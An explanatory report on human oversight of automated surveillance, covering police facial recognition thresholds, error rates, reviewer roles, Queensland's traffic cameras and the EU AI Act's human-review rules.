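# Human oversight and accountability in automated video surveillance

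## What does an automated surveillance system decide, and where can a person step in?

Automated video surveillance uses software to pick out faces, vehicles, objects or behaviour of interest in camera images. Police forces use it to find wanted people in a crowd, road authorities to catch drivers holding phones, and some schools to spot guns. When the software finds a likely case, it produces an alert, and in most systems a person, called the reviewer, has to look at the alert before anyone acts on it. The operator is the organisation that runs the system and acts on its output, and the vendor is the company that develops or sells the software.

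Human oversight includes the reviewer's check and the less visible work of choosing the system's settings, monitoring it and auditing its results. Accountability concerns who must explain and correct errors. Both depend on which decisions the software makes alone and which ones a person can see.

### From camera to consequence

Live facial recognition compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist, a set of images of people the police want to find. A camera on a van or a lamppost sends video to the software, which first finds each face in the picture. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, describes the steps that follow. The software turns the features of the face into a numerical template and compares it with the templates on the watchlist. Each comparison produces a similarity score, which measures how alike the two faces are to the software, not the probability that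 they belong to the same person. The operator sets a threshold in advance. If the highest score falls below it, the software blurs the face, deletes the template and raises no alert. Otherwise, it sends an alert with the street image and the watchlist image.

After an alert, officers compare the two pictures, decide whether they match and then decide whether to approach the person, according to the Home Office guide *Police use of facial recognition* (2025). Reuters' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026) describes an alert in Victoria, central London, that went to an officer in a control van. Officers on the street questioned a man briefly and let him go. Police later said that the alert concerned court-imposed restrictions and that there was no arrest warrant. The Western Australia Police Force states in *Live Facial Recognition Technology*,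 its public account of a five-month trial that ended on 31 October 2026, that an alert does not in itself justify an arrest. The force keeps alert details when an investigation or complaint requires them, and deletes biometric data after each deployment.

The software makes most of the decisions before a person is involved. In the Western Australian trial it scanned 1,380,882 faces and raised 292 alerts, so officers had roughly one face in 4,700 to check. The software alone dismissed the rest. It was surely right nearly every time, since few passers-by are on any list. But when it fails to recognise a wanted person, it leaves no trace, just as when it correctly passes over a stranger.

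The software can also reject a face before comparing it with anything. When the National Physical Laboratory (2023), a British measurement institute, tested the software that London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) use, extreme heat disabled the cameras at one deployment in Cardiff. The replacement camera captured smaller faces at worse angles, and the recognition rate fell significantly until the testers relaxed the settings for what counts as a usable face. They noticed the fall only because they had sent volunteers past the camera and knew how many it should have recognised.

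### What the systems are for

Live facial recognition led to 962 arrests by the Metropolitan Police in the year to September 2025, according to the force's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). Over a quarter were of people involved in violence against women and girls, and one man had been wanted by the courts for nearly ten years. The force argues that finding such people by other means takes far more officer time. London Assembly member Zoë Garbett objects in *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* (2026) that the Met has not published the true cost of its deployments, and that without it nobody can show the technology does more for public safety than the alternatives would.

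Retrospective facial recognition takes a face from recorded footage or a photograph and searches a database for it, usually after a crime. Every force in England and Wales uses it, and POST counts 252,798 searches in 2024. The software returns a candidate list, which ranks the most similar faces. A trained reviewer decides whether any of them is the person in the footage before passing a possible match to an investigator. The attraction is again speed, as the Home Office guide gives a time of hours rather than two weeks or more. Software has not replaced human recognition, though. The New Statesman's *Who polices policing AI?* (2026) reports figures, obtained by a former Met detective, showing that the force put names to 10,431 images of suspects in 2024–25, 2,126 of them through facial recognition.

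The operator of a retrospective search chooses how many candidates it returns and the minimum score a face needs to be listed (National Physical Laboratory, 2025). Without a minimum score, the search returns a full list even when the person is not in the database, so the reviewer has to be ready to reject every face on it.

Licence plate readers convert the plate in an image into text and look for that text on a list of stolen or wanted vehicles. Errors come from misread characters and outdated lists. Operators value the readers because they check every passing vehicle, and because stored readings let an investigator trace a car's movements afterwards. Weapon detection software classifies shapes in the image without a list, scoring how well each fits the category "gun". Because the system is meant to gain seconds, the reviewer has very little time. Traffic-offence cameras also classify images,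 checking through windscreens for a phone in the hand or a missing seat belt. They let an authority enforce a rule on far more drivers than patrols could stop. The driver often learns of the alert only when a penalty notice arrives, and so has no chance to explain at the roadside that, for example, the object was a wallet.

### False matches, missed matches and the threshold

Such a system can make two kinds of error. In a false match, the software reports that two images show the same person when they do not. In a missed match, a listed person passes and the software sends no alert. Lowering the threshold reduces missed matches but increases false ones.

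In the 2023 test of the Met's software, made by the Japanese company NEC, lowering the match threshold found more people but also produced more false matches. About 400 volunteers walked past police cameras a total of about 4,000 times during real deployments. The testers then compared the video with a watchlist containing the volunteers, to measure how often the software found them, and with 178,000 custody photographs of other people, to measure how often it mistook a volunteer for someone else. At a threshold of 0.64, the software found the volunteers on 79% of passes and made no false matches. At 0.60, it found them on 85% of passes and made false matches on 0.25%. At 0.56, it found them on 94% and made false matches on 1.15%.

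No match threshold eliminates both false matches and missed matches, because some pictures of different people score higher than some pictures of the same person. In the same study's still-image searches, the highest score between two different people, excluding a pair of identical twins, was 0.653. In thirteen of roughly 4,000 searches, two pictures of the same person scored lower than that, typically because of glare on glasses or shadow over the eyes.

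The length of the watchlist also matters, since every extra face is another chance of a false match. The National Physical Laboratory assumes that the false-match rate grows in proportion to the list. It expects about one false alert per 6,000 passers-by at a match threshold of 0.60 with a list of 10,000, using slightly looser face-detection settings that raised the share of listed people found to 89%. The Home Office guide gives the same two figures as the performance at the settings police use. But Reuters puts the Met's watchlist at about 17,000 people, which by the same arithmetic would mean one false alert in roughly 3,500. *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report* (Jacques, 2025) gives 0.60 as the Met's minimum threshold and 0.64 as its typical one. At 0.64 false alerts should be very rare, but the share of listed people found is probably closer to 79% than to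 89%.

Thresholds do not carry over from one vendor to another. For its *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), the National Physical Laboratory ran the same footage through a rival product that scores on a different scale, where a threshold of 55 finds 89% of listed people. The test also showed that the threshold affects who is wrongly flagged. At 50, with a list of 18,000, the expected rate of false alerts was 1 in 1,900 overall but about 1 in 375 for Black women. The College of Policing's *Key performance metrics*, guidance for forces in England and Wales, suggests a rate of 1 in 1,000 or lower in most scenarios. The test's rates are based on only 21 false alerts, from ten volunteers, but the laboratory judged the difference statistically significant and the algorithm not equitable at that setting.

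### Why a rare target makes most alerts doubtful

Even with a low false-match rate, many alerts can be wrong if few of the people passing the camera are on the watchlist. Suppose 50,000 people pass and 5 of them are listed. A system that finds 90% of listed people and wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 of everyone else will raise, on average, 4.5 correct alerts (90% of 5) and 5 false ones (1 in 10,000 of 49,995). About half the alerts are wrong. If 50 of the 50,000 were listed, the same system with the same settings would raise 45 correct alerts and still about 5 false ones, so only one in ten would be wrong.

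In general, with N passers-by, L of them listed, a detection rate t and a false-alert rate f, the share of alerts that are false is

f(N − L) / [f(N − L) + tL].

As L approaches zero, this share approaches one, however good the software is. British Transport Police came close to that limit. Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, reports that the force spent £320,000 scanning more than 500,000 faces at London stations and got one match, which was false, and no arrests. One false match in more than 500,000 faces is an excellent error rate, but it was also the only alert the system produced.

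### What the police figures show

The table compares the hypothetical deployments with published results. The Western Australian figures are the most recent full set. The Met had not published a 2026 edition of its annual report by that November, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*.

| Deployment | Faces scanned | Alerts | False alerts | False share of alerts | False alerts per face |
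|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical, 5 listed | 50,000 | 9.5 | 5 | 53% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Hypothetical, 50 listed | 50,000 | 50 | 5 | 10% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Western Australia Police Force, June–October 2026 | 1,380,882 | 292 | 9 | 3.1% | 1 in 153,000 |
| Metropolitan Police, September 2024–September 2025 | over 3 million | 2,077 | 10 | 0.5% | about 1 in 300,000 |
| British Transport Police, trial reported in September 2026 | over 500,000 | 1 | 1 | 100% | about 1 in 500,000 |

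Both large operators do far better than the hypothetical system. They use high thresholds, and the Met deploys in crime hotspots, where listed people are presumably less rare. The Met's record has also improved greatly since its early deployments. Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group that campaigns against the technology, counted 150 false matches among the force's first 175, from 2016 onwards.

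Police usually advertise the figure in the last column, false alerts as a percentage of faces scanned. For the Met, it is 0.0003%. For someone officers have just stopped, the relevant figure is the share of alerts that are false, about one in 200 in London and one in 32 in Western Australia.

The table does not include missed matches. The College of Policing notes that a force can measure them only by putting known people, such as its own staff, on a special watchlist and having them walk past the camera. If the system detected 79% of listed people on the street, as it did in the laboratory's test, the Met's 2,067 correct alerts would mean that it missed listed people about 550 times.

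The count of false alerts also depends on officers recognising them as false. Big Brother Watch observed some of those earlier London deployments and saw officers sometimes record a match as correct without stopping the person who had triggered the alert. A correct alert also doesn't necessarily mean that the police wanted to arrest someone. Fewer than half of the Met's alerts ended in arrest, and many of the others in such deployments are checks on registered sex offenders, who made up 146 of the people identified in the Western Australian trial. The UK government has acknowledged that it keeps no central record of arrests or convictions resulting from live facial recognition, so it is even harder to establish what happened afterwards.

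The totals also don't show who was wrongly flagged. The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* (2025) reported that eight of the ten people wrongly flagged by the Met's system were Black. The force replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. That is a fair statistical point, but ten errors a year are also too few to rule out bias.

### Where a person can step in

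Oversight takes three forms, and Western Australia's safeguards include all of them. Officers review every alert, a deployment can be stopped while it is running, and each deployment is evaluated afterwards.

When a person must approve each decision, often called keeping a human "in the loop", nothing happens to anyone until a reviewer agrees. Operators mention this safeguard most. It can catch false matches, though how often it does has to be measured, but it cannot catch missed matches, because the reviewer never sees them. A person can also monitor the system as it runs and halt or adjust it. A supervisor might notice a run of false alerts from one camera, or a camera that has gone unusually quiet, as the one in Cardiff might have. Finally, people can review the system as a whole, including the choice of threshold, the quality of the watchlist, tests with known people, and whether to use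 the technology at all. Only this last kind of review can reliably find missed matches, or a pattern of errors too sparse to show on any single day.

Several parties share this work. NEC, Cognitec and Idemia are the main vendors to UK police. A reseller may build another company's algorithm into its own product, so that the operator's contract is with a firm that did not write the software. Essex Police, for instance, use live facial recognition from two companies, Corsight AI and Digital Barriers, according to Biometric Update's *Essex Police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight, Digital Barriers* (2025). The operator is an organisation, but particular people within it are responsible for the system. The Western Australia Police Force's *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2025) lists a superintendent as responsible officer and a commander as executive sponsor, with NEC as vendor. Terms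 vary between documents. The EU's AI Act calls the operator the "deployer" and the developer the "provider", while British police guidance uses "LFR operator" for the reviewer, the person at the screen.

A false match most obviously affects the passer-by whom officers stop by mistake. It also involves the person on the watchlist, who may end up with a record that places them near the camera when they were never there, as the National Physical Laboratory points out in its 2026 evaluation.

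## Who inside the organisation checks the system's output?

Other people in the force determine which alerts an officer sees by deciding where to put the camera, whom to look for and how alike two faces must be to count as a match. The Metropolitan Police divide this work under a policy that took effect on 11 September 2024. Holgate and Farbey (2026), the judges who heard a High Court challenge to the policy, describe it in detail in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*.

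### A live deployment in London

An applicant who wants the cameras at a crime hotspot names the main types of offence there on a form. A tasking group under a Deputy Assistant Commissioner considers bids for police resources and may allocate the cameras. An authorising officer must approve the offence types and decide that the deployment is proportionate, which broadly means the expected benefit justifies scanning everyone who walks past.

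The policy restricts where these people can send the cameras. One permitted location is a crime hotspot, an area 300 to 500 metres across where the crime rate, or the rate at which crime is rising, is in the top quarter for the local command. The force identifies hotspots by dividing London into fixed hexagons with sides of 200 metres. It scores each hexagon by the number and seriousness of crimes over three years and the number of days on which they occurred, then adjusts the score for the neighbouring hexagons. Police can also identify hotspots from intelligence or their experience of where crime is likely. The force may also deploy the cameras to find missing people, to protect national infrastructure or a threatened public event, or to find a listed person who is at the location according to intelligence. It used them at the Notting Hill Carnival in August 2025 and for some hours at Heathrow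 Airport that November.

The approved offence types also limit the watchlist. At a crime hotspot, it can include people whom the local command reasonably suspects of one of those offences and people the force suspects of serious crime. Police must delete each list within 24 hours. A reviewer can do little about a mistake in the list. If an entry is out of date, the street and watchlist images still show the same person, so comparing them will not reveal that police no longer want him.

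The force also sets the threshold beforehand. Lindsey Chiswick, who took charge of the force's live facial recognition in 2019, said the choice of 0.64 followed the National Physical Laboratory's tests, according to the BBC's *Facial scanning cuts crime at a low cost, Met says*. The officers at the van therefore apply a standard they did not choose, but it is public, and anyone who disagrees with it can look at the tests.

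Under this policy, specially trained engagement officers judge whether a match is "viable" and what to do about it. An LFR Operator supports them and watches the video to make sure the system is working. Immigration Enforcement's *IE Facial Recognition Policy* divides the work the same way and calls the engagement officer's judgement "adjudication".

The software blurs every face that has not triggered an alert, so not even the live facial recognition (LFR) Operator can notice a missed match. Later checks depend on what the force keeps, and it deletes most footage within 31 days, so anyone who wants to re-examine a stop has to act quickly. Besides the force's own annual report, there is some outside review. In 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, audited the force's use of the technology.

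### The retrospective route

In a retrospective facial recognition (RFR) search, one person judges the faces and another acts on the result. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS RFR Policy Document* requires whoever requests a search to record that less intrusive methods have failed or would not work. An officer of at least inspector rank must approve searches that use the more sensitive images or several images at once. A trained analyst then selects the face to compare with the force's library, which is normally made up of custody photographs.

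The analyst must not assume that a highly ranked face is the right one. An analyst who accepts a match writes a report identifying the features that look alike, such as a scar or the shape of an ear. The report must also confirm that the analyst has considered the image quality, the lighting and the time between the two photographs. It goes to the investigator with a standard warning that the result is intelligence, not an expert comparison, and does not meet the legal requirements for identification evidence. The investigator then has to look for evidence, independent of the match, that links the person to the event.

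Two details of this procedure make it easier to accept a match than to reject one. An analyst who doubts a match, for example because of poor lighting, should consider asking a specialist team for a second opinion before rejecting it, but there is no such step before accepting one. The standard warning also includes an instruction for the investigator to record reasons for taking no further action. These steps are presumably meant to stop staff from dropping good leads, and officers must in any case be able to justify any use of their powers. But a second opinion protects an innocent person only if it comes before a match is accepted.

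The handover to the investigator is a weak point. An engagement officer on the street can compare the photograph with the person, while an investigator may start with only a name and a report. In November 2026 HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, reported that some investigators did not know that facial recognition results were intelligence rather than evidence. Some made too few enquiries before acting, and in a small number of cases officers relied so heavily on a result that they took inappropriate action. Inspectors also found that some users had submitted blurred pictures or pictures with several faces, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's account.

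### Queensland's phone and seatbelt cameras

Traffic cameras produce far more images to check than watchlists do, and Queensland divides the work between a company and two public bodies. Queensland's Department of Transport and Main Roads is responsible for the programme. Its vendor owns and manages the cameras and software, and the vendor's employees make the first human check, as in some school weapon-detection systems. Staff of the Queensland Revenue Office, part of the state treasury, decide whether to issue a fine.

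The software first filters out photographs that are unlikely to show an offence. An automatic step crops irrelevant details from the rest to protect people's privacy. One of the vendor's reviewers looks at each flagged photograph and either rejects it or refers it to the Revenue Office. Two people there review every case before the office issues a notice. The driver can contest the notice in court. The shares below are based on the number of cases at each stage in 2024, as reported in the Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025).

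| Stage | Number in 2024 | Share of the previous stage | Share of all AI assessments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessed by the AI | 208.4 million | – | 100% |
| Reviewed by the vendor's staff | 2.7 million | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Reviewed by the Revenue Office | 137,000 | 5.1% | 0.066% |
| Fines issued | 114,000 | 83% | 0.055% |

About one assessment in 1,800 ended in a fine. The vendor's staff rejected roughly 95 of every 100 cases they reviewed, so they spend most of their time clearing innocent drivers. The Revenue Office accepted about five in six, so its staff mostly see real offences and have to stay alert for the exceptions. They rejected 23,000 cases that a person had already approved, which is good evidence that the second human check has an effect.

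The vendor's reviewers handled about 7,400 cases a day. If each took ten seconds, the year's work would come to 7,500 hours, or four to five full-time jobs. The Audit Office does not report the time per case or the number of staff, so it is impossible to tell whether reviewers had long enough to check each case properly.

The figures also don't show how often two people at the Revenue Office disagreed on a case, or whether the 23,000 rejections reflect mistakes by the vendor's staff, unclear pictures or a stricter legal test. The 114,000 fines are not a count of proven offences, because the office later withdrew some of them. The first figure can include the same vehicle more than once, because the AI can assess one photograph for both a phone and a seatbelt.

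The largest gap in oversight is the 205.7 million assessments that no reviewer saw. The Audit Office notes that the AI cut the volume needing human review by 98.7%, but this figure measures saved work, not accuracy. If one in 2,000 of the discarded assessments contained an offence, the AI missed about 103,000 offences, nearly as many as led to fines. The true number may be far smaller, but the Audit Office gives no figure for missed offences, and only a check of the discarded images could establish one.

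Each week the department audits whether the AI's results agree with human assessments and meet accuracy standards. The vendor's contract includes performance targets for the AI's selection of photographs, and the department reviews them with the vendor every quarter. Revenue Office staff, who reject bad cases, attend those reviews and can help improve the system by reporting problems to the department, which passes them to the vendor.

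Auditors thought that the programme's oversight board, defined roles and risk owners were well placed to manage ethical risks, but they criticised the department for not establishing whether these arrangements were complete. It had relied mainly on privacy impact assessments and had not carried out the full ethical risk assessment that state policy had required since September 2024. It also kept no inventory of the AI systems it used. The department replied that the programme predated the policy, accepted the recommendations and promised a retrospective assessment by the end of 2025. The auditors examined how the department managed risk and did not judge whether the system was ethical, so their findings give little indication of how many drivers were wrongly fined.

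### Setting the threshold

When software sends fewer cases to people, they have less to check but miss more of its mistakes, so whoever decides how much it may filter out also decides how much human oversight there is. The Audit Office presents Queensland's 2.7 million vendor reviews as an advantage because they let people check more of the AI's output while its accuracy improves.

British police chiefs faced such a decision in 2024. The Police National Database holds more than 19 million custody photographs, which police forces search with software from the German company Cognitec. The Home Office commissioned an independent test of the software in winter 2023, while also working to increase the number of searches, according to its *Summary* of the results. In September 2024 police chiefs learned that the software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people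 aged 40 and under.

The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the UK's chief officers, responded by ordering a higher threshold. This greatly reduced the bias, but it also reduced the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%, and forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The council reversed its decision the following month. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, reports this from the council's documents, which describe the higher setting as having "a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness".

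The forces' concern was reasonable, because a search that wrongly returns nothing can leave a crime unsolved. But the 56% and 14% figures count searches that returned any face, right or wrong, so the fall between them does not measure how many crimes would go unsolved. Of every 100 searches, 42 that had produced a possible match no longer did, and some of those matches must have been false. To judge how much the forces lost under the higher threshold, the council would have needed to know how many of those matches were correct.

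The National Physical Laboratory's test measured the false positive identification rate, which is the share of searches for someone not in the database that still return a candidate. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the rate at one of the lower settings was 0.04% for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. It was 0.4% for Black men and 9.9% for Black women. In 10,000 such searches, the software would return a wrong face about 990 times if the subjects were Black women and about 4 times if they were white.

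A Home Office spokesperson defended the system by saying that people are involved at every step and that trained officers carefully review the results. This defence holds only if those officers reject wrong faces reliably, and equally reliably for every group. At a low threshold, a reviewer searching for a Black woman has many more wrong faces to reject, so even an unbiased reviewer would let through more errors about Black women. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Met's use of facial recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights.

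Forces had reported no wrongful arrests from database searches by November 2025, but nobody knows how many people police had questioned because of a wrong match. Outsiders cannot judge the present setting because the Home Office and the chiefs' council refused to disclose it. By December 2025, police chiefs had known of the bias for more than a year, but the regulator had only just learned of it. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), dated 5 December, the deputy commissioner said that her office had heard of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police.

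The Home Office has since bought a replacement. Its *Summary* (2025) describes tests of an algorithm from the French company Idemia, intended for a new national matching service, and reports no statistically significant bias. In the meantime, the Home Office and the chiefs' council introduced more staff training, reporting and equality assessments. Inspectors still described bias in the existing algorithm in November 2026.

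### What a reviewer needs

Reviewers need training, enough time, authority to reject the system's output and a way to report faults. The EU's AI Act legally requires operators to meet some of these needs. In Britain, the expectations come partly from BS 9347, a code of practice on the ethical use of facial recognition in video surveillance, which the British Standards Institution published in 2024. Its recommendations cover accountability and human oversight, but they bind an operator only if a contract or another rule requires compliance.

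The ICO's *Facial recognition in policing*, published in August 2026, reviews five audits of police practice covering South Wales and Gwent, Essex, Leicestershire, West Yorkshire and Greater Manchester. The ICO made 107 recommendations, of which the forces accepted 93 in full and 14 in part. Forces generally had a documented legal basis and complied better in live deployments than in retrospective searches. Training, staff's understanding of their roles and the clarity of senior oversight needed urgent attention. The audits covered data protection, were carried out with the forces' consent, and did not measure how often reviewers were right.

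Training varied between forces. In its first audit, the ICO (2025) found trained staff overseeing the technology in South Wales and Gwent. In a later audit, it found that the Met offered no refresher training on live facial recognition and kept no official record of who had completed the initial training. The regulator rated the Met's live and retrospective systems "reasonable" but made 29 recommendations. Three were urgent, all about retrospective searches, according to Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition*. Investigators need training as well as analysts do, because the inspectorate found the confusion about intelligence and evidence among people who receive the results.

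Reviewers face different time pressures in different systems. Engagement officers in London handle only a few alerts a day on average, but they have to decide before the person in the picture walks away. Queensland's reviewers can look at a photograph twice, but they have thousands more to check. Analysts running retrospective searches have neither problem until the number of searches grows. A Home Office minister has urged forces to double their use of the national database, according to the department's evidence to the UK Parliament. Without more analysts, that would halve the time available for each search.

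Staff must be able to reject the system's output in practice as well as on paper. The Revenue Office rejected one case in six, which suggests that its staff can. High Court judges record that the officers who stopped Shaun Thompson near London Bridge in February 2024, under the Met's earlier policy, doubted that he was the man on the watchlist but kept questioning him.

A reviewer who notices a fault also needs someone to report it to. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) reports that Essex Police paused live deployments after finding possible accuracy and bias risks. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police trial* reports that the force had passed those concerns to a working group and a strategic board, which monitored them. Pausing deployments means fewer arrests, so the people who receive such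 reports must be senior enough to order a pause.

Not every force has such people. Only some police boards treat facial recognition as a standing item, and Fraser Sampson, a former biometrics and surveillance camera commissioner, argues in *Why biometrics are an urgent agenda item for police oversight boards* (2026) that all of them should. ICO auditors thought the Met's data protection officer seemed "detached" from the management of retrospective searches. Greater Manchester had the weakest result. Biometric Update's *UK ICO finds police facial recognition use mostly compliant with data regulations* reports that auditors rated its retrospective searches only "limited" because the force had no policy for using the Police National Database and had not defined who did what.

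## What does the law require of human review?

Police forces and road authorities chose most of the arrangements described so far and can change them, but legislation limits that freedom. The EU's AI Act obliges vendors and operators to provide for human review. European and British data protection law restricts decisions that software takes alone, so an operator often needs to show that a person really took part. American law deals less with the review itself than with what police may do with a match afterwards.

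### The AI Act's rules on oversight

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies its main duties to "high-risk" systems, which include remote biometric identification. The Act defines this as identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a reference database, according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. The definition covers live and retrospective facial recognition, but not plate readers, which compare text, or cameras that detect a phone in a driver's hand.

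Article 14 requires the vendor to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The vendor can build safeguards into the product, specify measures for the operator to carry out, or both. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which carries the text as amended in July 2026, the system must enable the people overseeing it to understand its capacities and limitations, spot malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. It must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on what a machine suggests.

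Article 14(5) adds a rule that applies only to remote biometric identification. The operator may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. A shop guard who sees an alert and walks straight over to the customer would not satisfy this rule. Recital 73, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, allows the two people to come from one or more entities and to include the person using the system. Under the recital, it can be enough for the system's logs to record the two checks automatically. A guard on the shop floor and a colleague in a control room could therefore comply by each pressing a button. The article does not set a minimum time for the check or prohibit the second reviewer from seeing the first one's answer, although a second opinion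 is worth much less if it simply follows the first.

EU or national law can waive the two-person rule as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. A police force cannot grant itself this exception, but the exception is still available to the organisations that use facial recognition most. The rule applies most strictly to shops and stadiums, where data protection law already leaves little room for scanning faces.

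The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the operator's duties, which include assigning oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and following the vendor's instructions. If those instructions specify a measure such as the double check, the operator must carry it out. The operator must also monitor the system, suspend it if there is reason to think it presents a risk, and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. The logs could show, for instance, that a reviewer confirmed forty matches in two minutes.

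Article 26(10) covers retrospective searches by police. For a targeted search for someone suspected or convicted of an offence, they must ask a judge, or an administrative authority whose decision is binding and open to judicial review, for authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours. If the request is refused, they must stop and delete the data linked to the search. They need no authorisation for the initial identification of a potential suspect from objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. That probably exempts the most common kind of search, in which an investigator has a picture of an unknown burglar and wants a name. In either case, police may not take a decision with an adverse legal effect on a person, such as an arrest, based solely on the system's output. They must document every use of the system in the police file and report on its use each year.

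### Live police use

Article 5 is much stricter about live facial recognition. It bans police from using it in publicly accessible spaces unless the use is strictly necessary for one of three purposes. The first is searching for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. The second is acting against a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack. The third is looking for people suspected or convicted of offences that the Act lists and that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

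Even then, police may use the system only to confirm the identity of a specifically targeted person, and only if the member state has passed a law allowing it. They need prior authorisation from a judge or an independent administrative authority, although in an emergency they can start first and apply within 24 hours. They must also complete an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights. Here too, they may not base a decision with an adverse legal effect solely on the system's output.

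A deployment like those in London, at a crime hotspot with about 17,000 people on the watchlist, would be hard to reconcile with these conditions. The Act does not bind British police, but the comparison shows how much depends on decisions made before any alert, since a London reviewer could check every match correctly against a watchlist that a European judge might not have approved.

Article 5's limits on live recognition apply only to law enforcement, meaning work done by or for the police and similar authorities. A shop that scans customers for its own purposes is subject to data protection law instead.

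### What applies now

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744), came into force six days earlier and postponed them. The amended Article 113, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), sets 2 December 2027 as the new date for the systems listed in Annex III, which include remote biometric identification. Legislators postponed the rules because technical standards were late and national authorities were slow to be created, according to recital 40 of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). The prohibitions kept their original date, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives August 2026 as the start of their enforcement.

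| Provision | What it requires | Who must comply | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 4 | Measures to support staff's understanding of AI | Vendors and operators | 2 February 2025, in weaker form since July 2026 |
| Article 5 | Live police use only for listed purposes, with authorisation | Police | 2 February 2025 |
| Article 14 | Systems that people can oversee, and two people to confirm an identification | Vendors, and operators through the instructions for use | 2 December 2027 |
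| Article 26 | Competent, trained reviewers, logs, and authorisation for some retrospective searches | Operators | 2 December 2027 |

Article 4 is the Act's only general rule on training reviewers until late 2027, and it has been weakened. Vendors and operators previously had to ensure, as best they could, that staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Now they must take measures to support the development of staff's AI literacy, but they need not guarantee any particular level.

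Under the amended Article 111, the high-risk rules cover a system that was on the market before December 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities, including police forces, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but private operators have no such deadline. According to Recital 39 of the amending regulation, the exemption applies to a system's type and model, not to each unit. If a vendor sold one copy of a face-matching product in 2026, a shop could buy another copy of the same design in 2029, and nobody would have to meet the two-person rule. How much this matters will depend on how often vendors redesign their products. Face-recognition software changes quickly, but vendors now have a reason to describe each change as insignificant.

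### Responsibility for automation bias

Article 14 requires vendors to enable reviewers to be aware of automation bias, but much of what causes the bias is outside a vendor's control. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, compared the legal duties with the psychological research. The vendor controls the screen design and the instructions, while the operator decides how many alerts each reviewer handles, how long shifts last, what training reviewers get and whether anyone holds them to account for their decisions. Article 26, which governs the operator, does not mention automation bias.

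They propose reading the two articles together. If legislators thought the bias serious enough to name, the "competence, training and authority" that an operator must ensure should include awareness of it, at least where the operator controls the causes. This reading is plausible, but no court has adopted it yet. They also expect some vendors to try to meet the duty by adding a paragraph to the manual telling reviewers that people tend to trust machines, which would do little for an analyst with twice as many searches to get through. They argue that the article should require measures that reduce the bias, because it calls for oversight to be effective.

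Enforcing such a duty would be difficult. A single wrong decision rarely shows automation bias, since a careful reviewer can also mistake one face for another. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on psychologists who examine the working conditions and records, such as the time each decision took. They also worry that nobody may know the right answer against which to measure a reviewer. That problem arises with questions like whether a shortlist of job candidates is fair, but it is less serious in facial recognition, where a match is either right or wrong. An operator could add known false matches to the queue and count how many the reviewers reject.

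Regulators have not settled whether they will expect tests of that kind. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, note that an auditor with a checklist can quickly confirm that staff have been told about automation bias and that there is a stop button, but not whether reviewers catch errors. Trials with real reviewers would show this, but they cost more, need specialists and may have to be repeated whenever the software or the staff change. They warn that almost any arrangement could pass as compliant until there are concrete standards. For a police force that already tests its cameras with volunteers, the extra cost of testing the reviewers as well looks modest.

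### When is a decision automated?

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Exceptions apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. If the decision relies on sensitive data, including biometric data used to identify someone, it is allowed only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest laid down in law, and the operator must also have suitable safeguards.

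Because the rule covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, an organisation could try to avoid it by having a person click "confirm". The EU's data protection authorities tried to prevent this in guidelines they finalised in 2018. Under the guidelines, a person who routinely applies the machine's result without any real influence on it does not count as human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

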